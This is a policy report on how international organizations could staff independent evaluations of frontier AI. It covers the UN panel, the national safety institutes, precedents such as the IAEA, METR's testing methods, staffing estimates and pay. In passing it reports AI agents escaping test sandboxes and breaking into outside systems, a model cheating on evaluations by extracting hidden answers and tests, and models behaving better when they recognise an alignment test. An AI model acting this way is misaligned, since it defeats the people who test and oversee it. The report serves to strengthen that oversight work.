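# Staffing International Organizations to Evaluate Frontier AI Systems

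## Frontier AI testing and the international bodies now involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model can break into a mock computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Developers do most of this testing, and a small number of government institutes and non-profits do the rest. In 2026 the United Nations and some governments began asking for independent, international assessment, but few people know how to do this work.

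Nobody knows how capable a model is until it has been built and tested, so governments have used the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy for capability when defining the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for models that are the largest yet by that measure and may also endanger national security. It gives 10 to the 26th power arithmetic operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. This helps in planning a testing staff, because training runs of that size are rare and very expensive, and Belfield estimated that international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies.

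Outside assessors are useful because a company that has spent a fortune on a model would like it to pass its tests. They also help when people suspect companies of exaggerating the dangers of their models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings about their own products as a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had validated the behaviour in question.

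Many countries have no testing institute. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a press briefing on 1 July 2026, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera said that the US government had taken away two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, with a reinstatement only the night before. Most governments have no test results of their own to judge such a decision.

### The calls of autumn 2026

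On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met, at France's initiative, to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, and it followed several testing accidents that summer. In July, as Stanciuc recounts, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. Any organization that evaluates frontier models, including an international body, has to be able to contain them, so it needs security engineers as well as people who write good tests.

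Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what four speakers asked for when they briefed the Council. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to asking for an international testing function. He wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments, as well as global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. In Xinhua's account, none of the speakers said who would staff this work.

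It is a little odd that the heads of the companies being tested are among those asking for examiners. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". This may be sincere or an early bid to shape the rules, but the speeches don't commit the companies to anything.

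Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, in the last weeks of his term as Secretary-General, called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His proposed framework would include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that countries need credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems.

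During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There is less evidence of interest in a new institution. The Bridgetown summit's Call to Action, as Xinhua describes it, urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. An AFP report in the Express Tribune called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. In a statement about the UN's scientific panel, quoted by the Inquirer, the United States said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. China aims to build an alternative structure for AI governance, according to Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff's *A summer of AI summits reveals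 a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The American position matters most for testing. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, said at the July briefing that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. Without American cooperation, an evaluation body could examine only models that anyone can download and whatever companies chose to show it, and it would miss much of what governments are worried about.

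### What the existing bodies can do

The UN's own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied; the Secretary-General recommended the members and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, though Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) consider the panel's independence an unresolved question in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The co-chairs are Bengio and Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

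The panel cannot test models. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI outside the military domain. It must submit one summary report a year to the Assembly, with thematic briefs where it sees a need. The resolution provides no laboratory, no computing power and no right of access to any company's models. The Secretary-General has to find staff support "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary donations. In practice, the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO help the panel with logistics, administration and whatever else the members request.

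The panel has to work quickly even as a reviewer of evidence. Ressa said that the members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures through May that already felt old by July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

At the July briefing, Elizondo asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio replied that the panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would politicize its work and weaken its evidence. That is a reasonable defence of the panel's current role, but it also counts against turning the panel into a testing body when the General Assembly reviews its terms in 2027, since a finding that one company's model is dangerous would be highly political.

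*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is another synthesis of existing evidence and covers some of the same topics. It drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

Government testers work mostly in national institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since 2024 these institutes have been linked by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In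 September 2024, Belfield counted Germany and Italy as members and did not mention Kenya, so the early membership was evidently not fixed.

The Network's members compare methods and have run some tests jointly. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, written for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs, and improving elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Even these institutes have to ration their effort. The French institute published advice on testing when time, computing power, access and expertise are short, and it recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where those find something. The Network is a forum, so the people who run the tests remain employees of their own governments, and a country outside the ten members has no institute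 taking part.

The European AI Office differs from both in its legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, the executive of a supranational union, and under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act it may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Its enforcement powers over such models date from August 2026. No other international body has comparable power over AI developers, though the capacity of the Office's technical staff limits how much it can use that power.

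### Three older organizations and the limits of the comparison

People who want an international AI body usually cite one of three precedents. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure and seal material, and take samples for analysis. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools might carry over to AI.

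The World Health Organization (WHO) sets health standards and coordinates the response to outbreaks. Its two-year budget for 2026–2027 is about $4.2 billion, and cuts since early 2025 have reduced its staff from more than 9,000 towards 7,000. It assesses evidence, largely through committees of outside experts, and inspects the factories of manufacturers seeking its approval for a vaccine or medicine. It has no inspectors with a right to enter countries.

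The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It is by far the smallest of the three, with about 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €80 million. Its inspectors finished verifying the destruction of states' declared stockpiles in 2023, and they still inspect chemical plants. The OPCW sends its samples for analysis to outside laboratories that it has qualified.

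These organizations mostly inspect physical things. An AI model is software that its owner can copy in minutes, and someone has to run it to find out what it can do. Models also go out of date quickly. At the July briefing, Ressa gave the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, on which the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A finding about a reactor design can hold for years, but one about a model may lapse with the next release. The nuclear and chemical treaties bind states, which then open their sites to inspectors, but a few private firms hold the frontier models, and no treaty obliges their governments to give inspectors access.

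Belfield still makes a good case for the nuclear analogy, based on hardware. Frontier training needs huge, visible data centres full of scarce chips, and many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if extra computing power stopped bringing gains, or if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for such concentrated sites. Even if the case holds, counting chips can show inspectors where somebody is training a frontier model but tells them very little about what the finished model will do. Finding that out requires a different kind of specialist.

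### Proposals for an international AI body

The published proposals describe mandates in more detail than staffing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, sketched four possible bodies in July 2023. Its Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus on the model of the UN's climate panel, so it would need scholars willing to review the research literature. The UN's AI panel now comes close to this. The paper's Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance, "either independently or in association with industry groups". Its staffing needs depend mostly on which of these it does. To monitor independently, it would need its own evaluators. If it worked with industry, the developers' employees would do much of the testing, and the body would need people skilled enough to check their work.

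The third body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would spread access to the technology and has little to do with testing. The fourth, an AI Safety Project, would gather leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and models to work on. It is the only one of the four for which Ho and colleagues name staff as a difficulty. They write that the project might not get adequate access to models, and that drawing safety researchers away from the frontier labs might not be worthwhile. Several of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time, but that does not make them wrong, since a researcher who can change how a lab trains its next model may well do more good there. The argument is considerably weaker for evaluation, where much of a finding's value comes from its author not being paid by the developer.

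Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both spread benefits and police risks. It would grow in stages: first evaluations of frontier models, then a stronger Network, then safeguards agreed at AI summits, then monitoring of compliance, and finally trial inspections of data centres. States would join because membership would become a condition for importing advanced chips. The early stages assume that the national institutes already have evaluators and that the agency can build on their work. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades, longer than the single year Guterres allowed for a framework.

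Amodei suggested to the Security Council that states should be able to assess frontier models. This assumes that states have people who can do so, and most do not. In August 2026, Tabassi and colleagues summarized discussions among experts, who generally agreed that an independent evaluation ecosystem is needed beyond the AI safety institutes. That would mean many more private and non-profit evaluators than there are now.

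### Five routes to expertise

A multilateral body that needs expertise in evaluating frontier AI can get it in five ways, and it can combine them. It can hire evaluators into its secretariat, the permanent staff who answer to the organization and not to their own governments. It can borrow them from national institutes on secondment, a temporary posting with a right to return. It can keep a roster of vetted outside experts for particular tasks. It can run its own laboratory or approve outside laboratories to test on its behalf. Or it can rely on what developers disclose about their models and employ a smaller staff to check it.

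## What an evaluation involves and how many people it takes

All five routes are ways to find people for the same job, which is easy to underestimate. An evaluation that a government could act on is a small research project with a deadline. Evaluators have to decide which danger to look for, get access to the model, build tests, measure how well people do on the same tests, and interpret the scores. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long technical tasks on their own, has described its methods in enough detail to serve as an example.

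### METR's capability update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) measures how well publicly available models do the kinds of work that go into AI research. METR published the study on 20 November and credits eleven contributors.

Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are and not how long the model works on them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate the human time for each task, then have the model attempt every task several times, and then fit a curve of this kind:

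P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each model. The chance of success is one half when a = b·ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The curve doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

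In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

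Measurement is getting harder, as the title of the update indicates. METR warns that any figure above 16 hours from its previous set of tasks is unreliable, because the best models now pass most of those tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example from inside METR, where Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of them.

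The remedy is to build longer tasks, which is slow and expensive. If a task takes an expert 40 hours, three successful attempts take three working weeks of skilled labour, not counting attempts that are abandoned. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a set of tasks with room for two more doublings lasts about seven months. An international body that bought or borrowed a good set of tasks would have to replace it within the year.

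### Choosing the risk and getting access

An evaluation starts with a theory of how a model could do harm. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes mapping a path to harm and working back to the abilities that would make it possible. If the worry is a malicious novice, the test prompts should read as a novice would write them. This work takes a biologist, a chemist or a security specialist, depending on the risk, and sometimes secret information about who might attack and how. A weak team starts from whatever tests it already has, and may clear a model after a low score in one area of hacking, although AISI found that scores differ greatly from one area to another.

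Good evaluators also keep the question narrow. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) evaluated whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not assessing whether the model had any particular alignment properties, that is, whether it pursues the goals its makers intend.

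Next, someone has to agree with the developer on what the evaluators may use and for how long. This is mostly project management, with an engineer and a lawyer available to help, and the developer largely sets the terms. For Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it received more from OpenAI: the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

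An inexperienced team might agree to test only the public version of a model and take a refusal as proof that the model can't do something. The biosecurity organization SecureBio instead tested the same underlying model of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with different layers of protection switched on and off, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, which earlier OpenAI models had tended to refuse. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The gap was in a second line of defence, and testing only the finished product would have missed it because versions with the full set of safeguards had refused all along.

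### Building the tests and drawing out the model's ability

A good task is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success, preferably one that a program can check. In many of AISI's hacking tests, the model passes if it finds a "flag", a piece of text hidden on a target computer. For open-ended questions in biology or chemistry, experts write a marking scheme and another AI model applies it, after the team has compared that model's marks with human experts' marks. Building these tasks therefore takes machine learning and software engineers working with specialists in the subject.

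The most common fault is a test that a model can pass without having the ability in question. One study in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents had written for a standard benchmark and that had passed its automatic checks. Alignment tests can also mislead because a model that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave better during the test than it would elsewhere. In another METR note, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake.

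The next step is elicitation, for which AISI's staff list these main methods: rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further, getting round its safeguards, and surrounding it with software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and files. Skilled machine learning engineers can get much more out of a model than beginners can. A low score may therefore reflect the evaluators' limits as much as the model's, and a weak team cannot tell which. AISI itself said it had a long way to go before it could claim to match the most a determined user could achieve.

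Teams can also overestimate a model's capabilities by adjusting the scaffold on the same tasks they later score. METR and AISI both keep a small, separate set of tasks for elicitation.

### Running the tests and measuring people

METR runs each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs per model. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and the whole process, from setting up access to final analysis, takes at least one to two weeks. The work needs software engineers who can keep a large computing system running and security engineers who can contain the model, as the escapes of July 2026 showed. Attackers also target evaluators' own systems. METR disclosed in an August entry in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its servers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A careless team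 may record a crashed run as the model's failure, or stop the model before it has had enough computing time to finish.

Scores mean little without a comparison. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks under conditions similar to the AI's. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Recruiting these people and designing fair conditions for them requires skills in experimental science that are more familiar to psychologists than to programmers.

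These choices affect the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. METR's trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon on it, but a regulator who wants to know whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold has to rely on that model's horizon.

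Some evaluations also need people as participants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Trials like this come closer to measuring what a person can do with a model's help, which is what governments care about, but each one needs recruits, supervision and at least a day of everyone's time.

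### Checking, analysing and writing up

Someone then has to read what the model did. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR concluded that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Publishing the raw score would have overstated the model's ability, but failing every suspicious run might have understated it. Software flags the suspect runs, but at METR several people review them before anyone changes a score. These reviewers need to be good enough engineers to recognize an exploit.

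Statistical mistakes are harder to spot because the output still looks reasonable. In March, METR (2026) explained an error in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluation team needs at least one person who can do this kind of checking, and ideally a second who had no part in the original analysis.

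The report takes more negotiation than a newcomer might expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Without that right, readers could not have known how much they were taking on trust. In the Opus 5.5 case, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

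*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every report state its scope, reasoning and level of assurance. It also recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it expires, because changes to a system can make the conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Inexperienced authors tend to omit these conditions, and old findings then continue to circulate as if they described the current model.

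### How many evaluators

The size of the staff follows from a simple formula:

Evaluators needed = (evaluations a year × person-weeks each) ÷ (working weeks a year × share of time spent on evaluation)

Suppose a body evaluates 24 releases a year at 40 person-weeks each, for a total of 960 person-weeks. If its staff work 44 weeks a year and spend 60% of their time on evaluations, each contributes 26.4 person-weeks, so the body needs about 36 evaluators. All four inputs are assumptions, and the published evidence supports some of them better than others.

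The number of releases looks about right. METR's log of time horizons gained 15 models between late July 2025 and early May 2026, and METR names three other recent models that it had not measured. That makes 18 in under ten months, or about 22 a year, and METR does not claim to cover every model.

Figures for person-weeks are scarce because evaluators publish dates and names but not the hours staff worked. METR's *Updates* mention one member of staff spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents (three person-weeks) and two people spending three weeks on OpenAI's (six person-weeks). SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, has five authors and describes testing four models for sabotage of safety research. A team of five working for 18 days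 would use about 13 person-weeks. That is a plausible estimate for one risk when the tests already exist, though it combines SecureBio's timing with UK AISI's team size. Three risks would take 39 person-weeks at that rate, so 40 is a fair guess for a broad evaluation that needs few new tests.

The 60% is an assumption, because no source gives a figure. Evaluators spend the rest of their time building the next set of tests, and since tests stop being useful within months, 60% may be too high.

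| Assumptions changed from the base case | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|
| None (24 releases, 40 person-weeks, 44 weeks, 60%) | 36 |
| 80 person-weeks each | 73 |
| 13 person-weeks each (one risk, existing tests) | 12 |
| 40% of time spent on evaluation | 55 |
| 10 person-weeks for every release, 40 more for the six most worrying | 18 |

One trial with human participants or one set of week-long tasks could double the person-weeks, and therefore the staff needed. The last row follows the French institute's advice to start with light tests, an approach AISI has also piloted. AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks including the report, while its fullest tests can last several weeks. Light tests save time, but AISI's staff called it an open question whether they miss dangers that heavier tests would find.

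Releases also bunch together, which averages don't show. With 36 evaluators spending 60% of their time on evaluations, about 22 are working on them at any time, enough for two teams of ten. If each team needs four weeks, a third model arriving in the same month has to wait, and companies don't schedule launches around evaluators' availability. METR skips some releases for lack of capacity, although it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Besides its time-horizon work, its *Updates* list eight evaluations, reviews and red-team exercises between January and early November 2026. Twenty-four full evaluations a year would be about two and a half times that pace.

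A chemist also cannot do a security engineer's job, though the formula treats evaluators as interchangeable. A body that wanted two people in each of machine learning engineering, security, biology, chemistry, statistics and project management would need twelve before it had tested anything. It would also need lawyers, administrators and people to guard its computers, none of whom are in the count. Even so, 36 is a small number compared with the OPCW's staff of about 500. Filling that many posts would be harder than funding them, even at the pay such people can command, because developers and national institutes want the same few candidates.

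### How much of the work AI can do

AI already does a good part of the routine work. Once a test exists, software can launch a thousand runs, restart the ones that fail and mark most of the answers. AI can also read far more than people can. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can repeat them and checks can continue after a model's release.

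In the November update, METR had models invent new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. According to the same summary, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but presumably a design can clear the bar and still not be worth running. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, they improved quickly at designing evaluations, and a staffing plan that assumes they will stay weak at it could be out of date before the organization finishes recruiting.

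A test of research judgement supports the same conclusion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck could shift the result by about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. The researchers had discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only labels they felt strongly about, whereas an evaluator's daily decisions are often less clear-cut. However, choosing between research proposals is a different task from interpreting test results, though related, and a model might be better at one than the other.

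Experts disagree most about how to interpret results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with developers' own figures for real work. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the projections badly overstate what AI can do. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, so the gap may come more from how people read the chart than from the measurements. Souly and colleagues had a similar but smaller problem. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but two of them frequently refused to engage with the work, and a refusal is poor evidence of what a model would do if it agreed to help. More runs would not have settled that question or the one about METR's chart.

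Relying on AI for these judgements is also risky because the best model for reviewing transcripts may come from the company being evaluated or share the blind spots of the model it reviews.

If half of the 40 person-weeks go on running tests and half on designing and interpreting them, and AI takes over four-fifths of the running, each evaluation needs 24 person-weeks. The formula then gives a rough estimate of 22 staff, down from 36. Most of the posts lost would be junior engineering jobs, which are the easiest to fill. The body would still need nearly all of its senior scientists, and it would have fewer junior posts in which to train their successors.

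## Hiring permanent technical staff and how long they may stay

The most direct way to get senior evaluators is to hire them as staff. The organization then keeps what they learn about models and companies for as long as they stay. But the rules for hiring international civil servants suit inspectors and administrators, whose skills change slowly and who would otherwise probably work for governments. A good AI evaluator can choose instead to work for a national institute, a well-funded non-profit or a company that pays several times as much.

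### How an international civil service hires

In the UN system, and in organizations that follow its rules, internationally recruited specialists hold Professional posts graded P-1 to P-5, with two director grades, D-1 and D-2, above them. The organization sets a post's grade before anyone applies, and each grade has minimum requirements. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a vacancy notice from early 2026, requires an advanced degree and at least five years' relevant experience, or a first degree and seven years.

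That rule is reasonable for chemists, but in frontier AI it would exclude some of the best candidates because the field is so young. Someone who has tested AI agents since leaving university in 2023 is one of the more experienced people in the world at it, but would not qualify. The OPCW makes an exception for munitions specialists, who can substitute certified training and 11 years' experience for the degree, but that only helps older candidates.

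The EU ties pay to years of experience even more closely. Its contract agents are temporary employees in four function groups, and the fourth group is for specialists with degrees. According to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), these specialists enter at grade 13 with less than five years' experience, at grade 14 with five to 17 years, and at grade 16 with more. The scale has no higher entry grade for young specialists who are unusually good.

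The Chemical Weapons Convention makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, but also asks for due regard to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Member states take the geographical clause seriously. In a decision on tenure, the OPCW (2025) recalled that they had set up an action plan on geographical representation in 2023. The two aims would conflict more in AI, because few countries have people who have tested a frontier model. A body that hired purely on competence would draw most of its staff from the British and American institutes, while one that hired by quota would have few people who had done the job before. The OPCW's Associate Programme trains possible future inspectors, including people from states with little chemical industry. An AI body could copy it, though the first graduates would probably need a few years before they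 could lead an evaluation.

Language rules are a smaller obstacle. The OPCW requires fluent English and only prefers a second official language. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for staff that closed in September, requires thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory command of another. A Pole or a Spaniard who works in English already meets this requirement.

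A new OPCW inspector gets a two-year contract, renewable up to a limit of seven years, and spends the first six months on probation. The vacancy notice closed on 22 February 2026 and gave an expected start date of 17 August. That is almost six months, not counting the time taken to write and advertise the post. At the pace METR measured, the best model's time horizon would roughly triple between those dates. Senior posts can take longer to fill. In 2026 the OPCW reopened its search for a head of verification to attract more candidates, according to its notice *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, which offers $15,952 a month.

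Selection methods also differ. METR's *Careers* lists a coding test, take-home work, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office, though not every candidate does all of these. Candidates for the European AI Office must pass a computer-based multiple-choice test and may then have an interview. METR sees candidates do something close to the job. A public employer has to treat a large number of applicants alike, and a standard test makes that easier to show, but a standard practical exercise can also be fair. An organization that relied on general tests would find it hard to tell a strong evaluator from someone who only knows the vocabulary.

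### What the posts pay

The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) sets pay for most of the UN system. Staff usually pay no national income tax on it, and the organization deducts an internal tax instead. What remains is the net base salary, which the UN then raises according to the cost of living at each duty station:

Net pay = net base salary × (1 + post adjustment ÷ 100)

The ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* (2026) sets the net base salary for a P-4, a mid-career specialist, at $86,027 at the first step. *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026) lists February post adjustments of 56.3% of net base salary for Austria, 93.8% for Switzerland, 75.6% for New York and 50.8% for the Netherlands. A new P-4 therefore earns about $134,000 in Vienna, $167,000 in Geneva, $151,000 in New York or $130,000 in The Hague. A new P-5 earns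 between $156,000 in The Hague and $200,000 in Geneva. These amounts are before pension and insurance contributions.

These are good salaries, but a UN body could not raise its evaluators' pay on its own. The ICSC ties Professional pay to that of the US federal civil service and keeps the average UN advantage at or below 17%. In February it stayed within that limit by holding the New York adjustment about 2% below what the cost of living there would have justified. A 2026 review of UN pay left the limits unchanged, according to *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly*, from FICSA, a federation of staff unions. A UN agency that wanted to pay engineers more would have to give them directors' grades, and even the top step of D-2 comes to about $270,000 in New York. A new organization outside the common system could set its own pay scale if its members agreed to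 fund it.

The EU's contract agents, who share one pay scale across EU bodies, earn much less than OPCW inspectors. *Remuneration* (2025), from the EU's fusion energy body, Fusion for Energy, lists basic pay for the specialists' group at €4,449 to €8,250 a month at the first step, depending on grade. Grade 14, the entry point with five years' experience, pays €5,034. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, calculates that someone at this level takes home €4,878 a month with the allowance for living abroad, or about €58,500 (roughly $69,000) a year. Take-home pay would be slightly lower in Brussels. An OPCW inspector with the same minimum experience earns $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. The EU take-home figure is after pension and insurance contributions and the OPCW figure is before them, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, but still wide.

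The Commission can pay more when it hires staff as temporary agents. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists their basic pay as €6,153 a month at AD 5, the lowest administrator grade, and €18,695 at AD 14. A senior scientist on that scale could earn more than many university professors.

METR says it offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and its advertisements support this. An older, undated advertisement for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of a METR advertisement from March, gives a range of $285,548 to $503,116. Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a blog post that mocks the salary, reports that by September METR was offering $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist. Although the jobs differ, the rise is large, with the bottom of the September range above the top of the undated one.

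| Post | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU contract agent, grade 14, Frankfurt | about €58,500 | After tax, pension and insurance; includes allowance for living abroad |
| OPCW inspector, P-3, The Hague | about $105,000 | After internal tax |
| UN specialist, P-4, first step, Vienna | about $134,000 | After internal tax |
| UN specialist, P-5, first step, Geneva | about $200,000 | After internal tax |
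| METR technical staff, March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 | Before tax |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | can exceed $1 million | Whole package, before tax |

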